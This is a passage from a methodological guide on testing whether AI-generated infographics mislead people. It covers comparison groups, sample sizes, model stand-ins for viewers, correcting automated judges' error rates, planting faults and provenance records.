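On the speed limit question, confidence among residents who answered wrongly is 80 with the infographic and 58 with the plain chart. Someone who is wrong but unsure may look up the facts, while someone who is wrong and certain probably won't. The tester should always report the share of wrong answers next to this measure, because otherwise a visual that left only one resident wrong would score badly if that resident were very confident. Multiplying the share of wrong answers by the confidence score gives a combined figure of 0.70 × 80 = 56 for the infographic and 0.35 × 58, or about 20, for the plain chart.

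For estimates, the tester has to decide beforehand how far off an answer must be to count as wrong. Bharti and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 10 percent of the true value. For a fall of 12 percent, that rule would accept only answers from 10.8 to 13.2 percent, which seems too strict for people answering from memory.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Without a comparison group, a tester could blame a visual for errors that people would have made anyway. In the *CHARTOM* experiment, 69 percent of answers were wrong for bar charts with a compressed vertical axis, but 76 percent were wrong for the normal versions. The errors probably came from hard questions rather than the compressed axis.

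Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) subtract this kind of background error when they test AI models in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. Each model chooses from seven ordered answers. Suppose the right answer is option 3. A model that picks option 4 from the plain chart and option 6 from the misleading one has errors of 1 and 3, so the misleading design gets a score of 2. The same subtraction works for groups of people. In the invented results, the belief error is 19 points with the infographic and 5 with the plain chart, so the infographic adds 14 points.

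The plain chart should be competently designed and have the same totals, dates and surrounding text as the infographic. An ugly or confusing chart would make the infographic look better than it is. The infographic differs from the plain chart in both its axis and its arrow, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences misled viewers. The tester could find out by adding a version with only the cut axis and another with only the arrow.

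A table is a useful comparison, but it isn't always the best way to present facts. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical risks in which 65 percent of people understood the main message from a bar graph and 57 percent from a table. When people had to extract specific values, 67 percent succeeded with the table and 62 percent with the graph. The fairest comparison is with whatever the city would otherwise publish, whether that is a table or an ordinary bar chart.

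### How many people, and when to ask

The number of viewers needed depends on how much their answers vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. A common rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

viewers per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the tester needs about 13 people per group to detect the 17-point gap between the table and the infographic, and 400 per group to detect a gap of 3 points.

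Small tests can therefore catch serious distortions, but they are weak evidence that a visual doesn't mislead. Lo and colleagues compared five ways of explaining misleading charts in two experiments with 125 people each, and found no significant differences between them. By the same rule, an experiment with about 25 people per method would be likely to detect only gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. In a test of the infographic, that would be 12 points, as much as the whole fall in deaths. Testers who want to show that a visual is acceptable should set the largest acceptable extra error in advance, say 3 points, and check that the entire confidence interval is below it.

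Questions asked right after viewing measure what a visual conveys, but some false beliefs may outlast the numbers that came with them. A resident might forget the number 44 within a week and still remember the arrow. *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative* (Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda) cites research suggesting that tasteful decoration helps people remember a chart's message, which would be a drawback if the message is false. If residents will vote on the speed limit next month, a second round of questions a few weeks later is worth running. Some participants should answer only in that later round, because answering once can help people remember. The tester needs to recruit extra people, since some won't come back.

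### Prior attitudes and chart-reading skill

Xiong and colleagues ran their experiment twice. They found that people's existing beliefs about gun control biased their answers, but found no significant bias from a belief they had given people about a skin cream. A tester who replaces the city's speed limit with an invented one to keep politics out of the experiment could therefore miss errors caused by existing beliefs. It is better to recruit residents, balance the groups by their initial support for the limit, and report the results for supporters and opponents separately.

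People also vary in how well they read charts, and skill with ordinary charts doesn't guarantee skill with misleading ones. The CALVI test has 45 questions about misleading charts and 15 about ordinary ones, all on fictional subjects so that people can't rely on prior knowledge. Each person answers 30 of the 60 questions, which takes about 20 minutes. When 497 people tried an early version, they correctly answered 80 percent of the questions about ordinary charts but only 39 percent of those about misleading charts. Scores on the two kinds of question had an estimated correlation of 0.63.

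A tester can copy CALVI's use of two types of wrong answer. At least one is the answer a participant would choose if misled by the design, and any others are wrong for unrelated reasons. For the infographic, a participant misled by the bars would choose "Deaths fell by more than half", while one who chose "Deaths rose" probably wasn't paying attention. Bharti and colleagues count every wrong answer as a sign that the chart misled someone, which is simpler but doesn't separate the two types.

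In the CALVI tryout, 124 people saw a pie chart whose slices contradicted the percentages printed on them. Of these, 86 answered according to the percentages and 22 according to the slices. Similarly, many residents might work out the fall from the correct numbers above the infographic's bars. They may still judge the change by eye, so the tester should also ask how large the fall seemed and compare their answers with the table group's.

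CALVI should come at the end of the session, because seeing 15 misleading charts in a row would make anyone suspicious. The tester can then report the infographic's effect on people with low, medium and high CALVI scores. The tester should also report the average effect, because a figure for a single skill level can hide a distortion, as it did in the Bluebeak experiment.

### Asking people to predict the data

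Some news sites ask readers to guess the data before revealing it. Heyer and colleagues tested this with an interactive story about the US opioid epidemic. Some participants set bars to the heights they expected, saw the real values next to their guesses, and wrote about the gap. Others only viewed the data, and still others predicted or viewed the same data as text.

The people who made predictions were more surprised by the data than those who only viewed it, and their comments more often showed signs of learning. But their attitudes didn't change significantly more than the other group's. Heyer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which predicting the data improved people's recall of it.

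This creates a problem for a viewer test, because asking participants what they believe beforehand is a mild way of making them predict the data. A participant who has just guessed that deaths fell by 5 percent may look at the chart more carefully than a resident who scrolls past it. To measure this effect, the tester can ask only half of each group beforehand, then compare the two halves' answers afterwards. Participants shouldn't see their guesses next to the data unless the published visual will also show readers their own guesses.

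### AI models as stand-ins for viewers

Recruiting hundreds of residents takes time and money, so researchers have considered showing visuals to AI models instead. Misleading charts do mislead models. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of thirteen models on 140 tasks on simulated websites, such as choosing which region should get priority. The models completed 77 percent of the tasks when the site showed a plain chart and 43 percent when it showed a misleading version. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84 to 51 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85 to 54 percent. In 89 percent of the cases where a model succeeded with the plain chart but failed with the misleading one, it made the specific mistake that the misleading chart suggested. A general warning about misleading charts raised the average for six models only from 41 to 46 percent.

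A model standing in for people also has to make its mistakes on the same charts as they do, and models can differ in which charts mislead them. In results Mahbub and colleagues published in July 2026, truncating the axis of a bar chart added 0.38 points of error on a seven-point scale for GPT-4o, but none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who used Gemini as a stand-in might have judged the infographic's axis harmless. Upside-down axes added 1.97 points for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Gemini.

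Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, developed a way to check whether a model can stand in for human viewers. For each question, they calculate the share of people who answer correctly and the share of the model's repeated attempts that are correct, then correlate the two across all the questions. They also correlate the results of one half of the human participants with those of the other half to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach. On CALVI, GPT-4V, an early model that can read images, reached 0.31, against a ceiling of about 0.99. Newer models are far more capable, but Verma and colleagues caution that greater accuracy doesn't show whether a model solves chart problems the way people do.

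Vision-language models probably make different mistakes from people when reading charts, because some of their errors have a cause that is unlikely in people. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced some errors to the handoff between the part of a model that processes images and the part that processes language. The first part contained the correct positions of the data points, but the model still wrote down the wrong ones.

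Another approach is to ask a model how many people a chart will mislead. Bharti and colleagues reported results from ten models in June 2025. Models and students mostly had trouble with the same kinds of manipulation (the rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 means the same order). But when the models predicted what share of students would answer wrongly, they were off by 24 to 46 percentage points on average. Judging from the published averages for each kind of chart, someone who answered "50 percent" every time would have been off by about 28 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did better than this constant guess.

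Telling a model to act like a less skilled reader doesn't seem to help either. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 take a test on ordinary charts while playing people with low, medium and high skill. It scored 75, 73 and 75 percent respectively, compared with about 65 percent for real people. The roles also made its results a worse guide to which questions people find hard, lowering the correlation with human difficulty from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.31.

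According to Panda, simulated viewers are suitable for comparing early designs and trying out a questionnaire, but not for a final evaluation. For the city's chart, the tester could use a model to find an ambiguous question before paying 400 people to answer it, but shouldn't include the model's answers in the results.

### Blaming a visual for its audience

A viewer test may seem to penalize a good visual for its audience's misconceptions. If many residents are already sure that lower speed limits save lives, they may credit the new limit whatever the chart shows, and the chart is then blamed for a belief they already held.

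The comparison groups largely correct for viewers who already firmly believed the limit worked. In the invented results, 30 percent of the people who saw only the table also said that the figures show the limit worked. Random assignment puts about the same share of firm believers in every group, so the tester faults the infographic only for the 35-point difference between its viewers and the plain chart's. The plain chart isn't unfaithful just because 35 percent of its viewers got the question wrong, but it did fail to help them, and the official might try a clearer note and test it again.

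The objection has more force when a visual triggers a misconception that a table would not. Suppose adding a dashed line labeled "New speed limit" to the plain chart raises the share of wrong answers from 35 to 50 percent. The line is accurate, but the official chose it for this audience and could have foreseen the mistake. The tester should record the mistake as a failure to communicate, separately from errors of content, because the remedy is to explain or remove the line, not to correct a fact.

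Viewers' misconceptions can also make a false visual score well in a test. Suppose residents distrust the city so much that they believe only half of any improvement it reports. If the true fall is 12 percent, an accurate chart would leave them believing in a 6 percent fall, while a chart that wrongly showed 24 percent would lead them to the correct figure. A wrong number in a chart should therefore count as an error even when viewers end up with correct beliefs.

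## Checking the automated judge and reaching a verdict

A person can check one chart by hand, but a large test needs far more answers than people can supply. IGENBENCH used a model to answer 5,259 questions for each of ten generators, more than 52,000 answers in all. Anyone who relies on such a judge needs to know how often it misses faults and how often it reports faults that aren't there.

### What agreement on averages leaves out

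Tang and colleagues chose their judge by comparing twelve models with people who had answered the same questions. For each model, they drew 25 items at random, averaged the people's scores and the model's scores on those items, and repeated this 100 times. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.75 for GLM-4.5V and 0.70 for GPT-5-mini.

Gemini's average rises and falls with people's, but its individual verdicts could still be unreliable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If Gemini wrongly passed three of 25 items and wrongly failed three others, its average would match people's even though six verdicts were wrong. Correlation is also unaffected by constant leniency, so a judge that always scored 10 points too high could still have a correlation of 1 with people's scores.

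The choice of judge can change a generator's score considerably. On 30 infographic requests, Google's Nano Banana passed 42 percent of the questions according to Gemini, 53 percent according to GPT-5-mini and 63 percent according to GLM-4.5V. But the three judges ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order.

Gemini is Google's own model, but it showed no sign of favoring Google's generators. The gap between Google's two generators and the other eight was between 34 and 36 points with every judge. Tang and colleagues point out that Gemini scored Google's generators lower than the other judges did, but this is weak evidence because Gemini scored all ten generators lower.

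### Looking at the picture or running code

*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of checking a written description against a chart. In two, a model looked at the chart and judged the description directly. In the other two, a model extracted the data from the picture, and then a model wrote code to check the description against those data. The researchers tried each approach on whole descriptions and on descriptions that a model had split into separate facts.

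The test used 16 descriptions with 938 checkable points. Judging the whole description directly worked best, with an F1 score of 0.91. It caught 88 percent of the errors, while running code on separate facts caught 73 percent. Some of the code had faulty logic, such as a program that should have checked whether many points clustered in a region but required only one. Splitting the descriptions also lost meaning. "Significantly increases" became "increases", so the checker could no longer detect an exaggeration. A tester who writes atomic questions should keep such qualifiers in them.

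This result doesn't mean looking is better than measuring. The code had to work with numbers a model had read from the picture, whereas someone testing a code-drawn chart can take exact values from the file. The test was also small, and two of the researchers decided the right answers by looking at the charts, which may favor a method that also looks at them.

### How well models spot misleading charts

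Some judges have no reference facts and must decide from the picture alone whether a chart is misleading. *Is this chart lying to me?* tested nine models this way in 2025 on Misviz, where about 70 percent of the charts are misleading. The table shows three of them, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts wrongly flagged | Misleading charts with exactly the right faults named |
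|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| GPT-o3 | 90% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96% | 76% | 5% |

Qwen flagged the largest number of misleading charts, but only because it flagged nearly every chart. GPT-o3 was more selective, but its false alarms would still be a serious problem where misleading charts are rare. If 5 in 100 charts were misleading, it would flag about 34 of the 100, and only 4 or 5 of those flags would be correct.

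In a sample of 30 mistakes by GPT-4.1, 14 came from misapplying the definition of a fault, such as reporting two vertical axes on charts that merely had several lines. Another 10 came from misjudging the size of bars or slices, which software can measure.

Newer models have since replaced the leaders in this test. A tester who uses a newer model should measure its false alarms instead of assuming that they have gone away.

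### Planting faults

To measure a judge's errors, the tester needs visuals whose faults are already known. One way to get them is to plant the faults:

1. Collect visuals of the kind the judge will see, and have people confirm that they match their reference facts.
2. Copy some of them and plant one fault in each copy, such as a wrong bar height, a reversed arrow or an axis that starts at 40.
3. Have a second person confirm that each fault is visible and would matter to a reader.
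4. Mix the faulty copies with sound visuals in random order, and run the judge with the same instructions it will get in the real test.
5. Count the share of faulty visuals it flags (the catch rate) and the share of sound ones it flags (the false-alarm rate).

The tester should report the catch rate separately for each kind of fault, since an average of 80 percent could combine 98 percent for misspelled titles with 40 percent for wrong bar heights. Recording how often the judge identifies the planted fault also helps, because it may flag a faulty chart for the wrong reason.

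In *VisAudit*, Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026) planted faults in sound charts by changing the code behind them, for example by swapping legend labels, dropping a data series or giving an axis the wrong name. They made 1,900 faulty charts with one to three faults each, and added 300 sound charts to catch models that "repair" charts that have no faults. When models had to fix the charts without being told what was wrong, the best one fully repaired 47.4 percent of the faulty charts, though it may have noticed more faults than it fixed.

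None of the ten kinds of fault in *VisAudit* would cover the faults in the city's infographic. *VisAudit* uses "axis truncation" to mean that the axis cuts off a data value, which an axis from 40 to 50 does not do. It also has no category for an arrow that suggests an unsupported cause. A tester worried about these faults has to plant them.

An AI-generated image has no code to change, but another model can plant an error by editing the picture. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that made a shop sign read "COEFEE" or a shadow point toward the light, and people reviewed every edit. The paper also includes written answers about images with planted errors, for a total of more than 4,000 cases. The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Qwen3.5 model. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors, and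 they did worse on generated pictures than on written answers.

The judges were most reliable when they saw the faulty version next to the original. That rarely helps in practice, because a tester who already has a correct version could use it. Khan and colleagues also found that judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. To avoid this, the tester can ask the judge about each requirement separately and work out the verdict from the answers, instead of asking for an overall score.

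Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a generator makes on its own, so the tester should also have people label a random sample of real output. At least two people should label each visual and settle their differences before they see the judge's verdict, because people disagree about faults too. Misviz's annotators all had PhDs, but their agreement on which faults a chart had was only 0.53 (1 would be perfect).

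### Correcting the judge's count

Once the tester knows both error rates, they can correct the judge's count of faulty visuals. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of faulty infographics, wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones, and flags 30 out of 100. If *x* of the 100 are faulty, then:

0.80*x* + 0.05(100 − *x*) = 30, so *x* = 25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 33

The general formula is:

true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

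Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated judges. The correction estimates how many infographics are faulty but can't identify which ones. Of the 30 the judge flagged, about 27 are faulty and 3 are sound. About 7 of the 70 it passed are also faulty.

The estimate of 33 percent is also uncertain. If the tester measured the judge's error rates on 100 faulty and 100 sound infographics, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent interval from about 21 to 47 percent. Running the judge on thousands more infographics would narrow the interval, but reducing the margin to 5 points in each direction would also require people to check more infographics to measure the judge's error rates.

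The correction only works if the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. When the catch rate is barely above the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies errors. With rates of 50 and 40 percent, for example, an error of 1 percentage point in the share flagged changes the corrected estimate by 10 points. The estimate can also be negative, which happens when the share flagged is below the false-alarm rate. If the judge in the first example flagged only 3 infographics in 100, false alarms alone could explain all of them.

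*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to text. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a set with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumes the rates are the same throughout.

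That assumption is risky when a tester compares two generators. Suppose 40 percent of generator A's infographics are faulty and 50 percent of generator B's. B's faults are harder to see, so the judge catches 80 percent of A's faulty infographics but only 50 percent of B's. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for both, it flags 35 percent of all A's infographics and 27.5 percent of B's. If the tester corrects both figures with the rates measured on A, the estimated fault rates are 40 percent for A and 30 percent for B, so B appears to be better although it is worse.

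*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, although the judges were grading answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the gap between Mistral Large's catch rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The tester should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each generator.

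### Polish and shared blind spots

A judge may miss more of one generator's faults because that generator's visuals look more attractive. *ChartJudgeBench* lists a preference for good looks among the causes of judges' mistakes, along with invented details, excessive strictness and the order in which a judge sees two charts. The tester can measure the effect by planting the same wrong number in plain and decorated versions of charts and comparing how often the judge catches it.

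Automated judges can be lenient even with severely flawed diagrams. In the tests for *SciDiagBench*, Wang and colleagues found severe defects, such as missing characters and overlapping text, in 98 of the 110 diagrams made by the AutoFigure system. The judge, GPT-5.4, missed the defects in 52 of those 98 diagrams, and in 39 of the 52 it treated them as good features. In the other 46 it noticed the defects but deducted fewer points than its instructions required.

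Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. When people preferred one of two diagrams, its scores favored the same one in 86 percent of pairs, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5.4, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Gemini had detailed instructions that the researchers had adjusted to people's preferences for each type of diagram. With general instructions, its agreement fell to 70 percent. Even with the detailed ones, its choice between the two diagrams changed about 12 percent of the time when it scored them again, so a tester should run the judge more than once. (Agreement with preferences doesn't establish accuracy, because polish can sway people as well.)

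A judge may also have the same blind spots as the generator or the audience. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) found that misleading charts deceive models as they do people. In Li and colleagues' test of AI agents on simulated websites, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of only 0.17 more steps per task with misleading charts than with plain ones, so its behavior gave little sign that it had detected a problem. Mahbub and colleagues tested ten models on 1,600 pairs of charts and found that the larger ones were not consistently harder to mislead, so using a larger model isn't a dependable remedy.

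Adding a second judge from another company may help. If each judge misses 20 percent of faults, both will miss only 4 percent if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 20 percent if they tend to miss the same faults. Running both judges on the same planted faults shows how much their mistakes overlap. Specific questions also help. Two judges are less likely to make the same mistake on "Is the last bar 88 percent as tall as the first?" than on "Is this chart misleading?", and a program can measure the bars without relying on a judge's opinion.

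### Deciding on a visual

The tester should fix the decision rule before seeing any results. Each requirement gets a pass, a fail or an unknown, and the verdict follows from the critical ones:

- One confirmed critical fault rejects the visual.
- If a critical requirement is unknown, a person has to look at it. If that person can't settle it either, the maker has to remove the doubtful element or mark it as uncertain.
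- If every critical requirement passes, the visual is acceptable, and the maker corrects any minor errors or notes them in the record.

Some of an automated judge's flags are false alarms, so a person should confirm or overturn each one by citing a measurement or a source. They should not overturn a flag just because the picture seems fine.

The city's infographic fails under this rule because its arrow implies an unsupported claim, even though its printed totals are right. If a background photograph in another version hides the bottom of the bars, nobody can tell where the axis starts. The judge should then return "unknown", and a person can ask for the original file.

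Averages across many visuals can also hide severe errors. Suppose two generators each make 100 infographics with 10 requirements apiece, and each gets 97 percent of the requirements right. The first generator's 30 errors are misspelled captions on decorative icons, while the second's are wrong death totals in 30 different infographics, none of which should be published. A report should therefore give the share of visuals with a critical fault next to any average.

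How much a person should recheck depends on the harm an error could do. With the judge that flags 30 of 100 infographics, a person who reviewed only those 30 would miss about 7 faulty ones. That might be tolerable for drafts, but a person should check every animation that a jury will see.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose a tester carefully checks 60 infographics chosen at random from a generator's output and finds no critical faults. If the true fault rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For a rate of 5 percent, the chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. A clean sample of 60 therefore can't rule out a fault rate of nearly 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

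If the tester finds no faults, dividing 3 by the number of visuals checked gives an approximate upper limit on the fault rate. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs about 300 visuals with no faults. For 60 visuals, one fault raises the limit from 5 percent to about 8 percent. These limits hold only if the tester notices every fault. If a judge that catches 80 percent of faults checks 60 visuals and flags none, the limit is about 6 percent.

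These limits apply only to visuals like the ones in the sample. If the company updates the generator, or the official starts asking for maps instead of bar charts, the tester needs a new sample. Even a very low fault rate doesn't show that a particular chart is free of faults, so an official who is about to publish a chart needs somebody to check it.

### What should accompany the visual

Other people can question a verdict only if they can see how the tester reached it. For the city's plain chart, the record could look like this:

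| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and facts | The stated purpose and the full list of reference facts, with sources |
| Origin | The model and its version, the date, the prompt, the data file and the program |
| File | The final version and its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it |
| Checks | The result for each requirement, and the person or tool that checked it |
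| Judge | The judge's version and instructions, with its catch and false-alarm rates |
| Unknowns | The speed limit's effect on deaths, and the note in the chart that says so |
| Decision | Corrections, remaining minor errors, and the name of the person who approved the chart |

Most residents will never open this record, so the chart itself must include everything they need to read it correctly.

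A provenance label can supply part of the entry on origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a widely used standard for such labels. Software that follows it attaches a signed statement to a file, which can record the tool that made the picture, whether AI was involved and any later edits. Anyone can check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since.

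The signature doesn't show whether the picture is true. The city's misleading infographic could carry a valid label with the right generator and date even though its axis starts at 40. The accurate chart might have no label if it was shared as a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's signed statement. For a reconstruction, a label can show viewers that AI made the scene, but they would need the record to find out which details rest on evidence.
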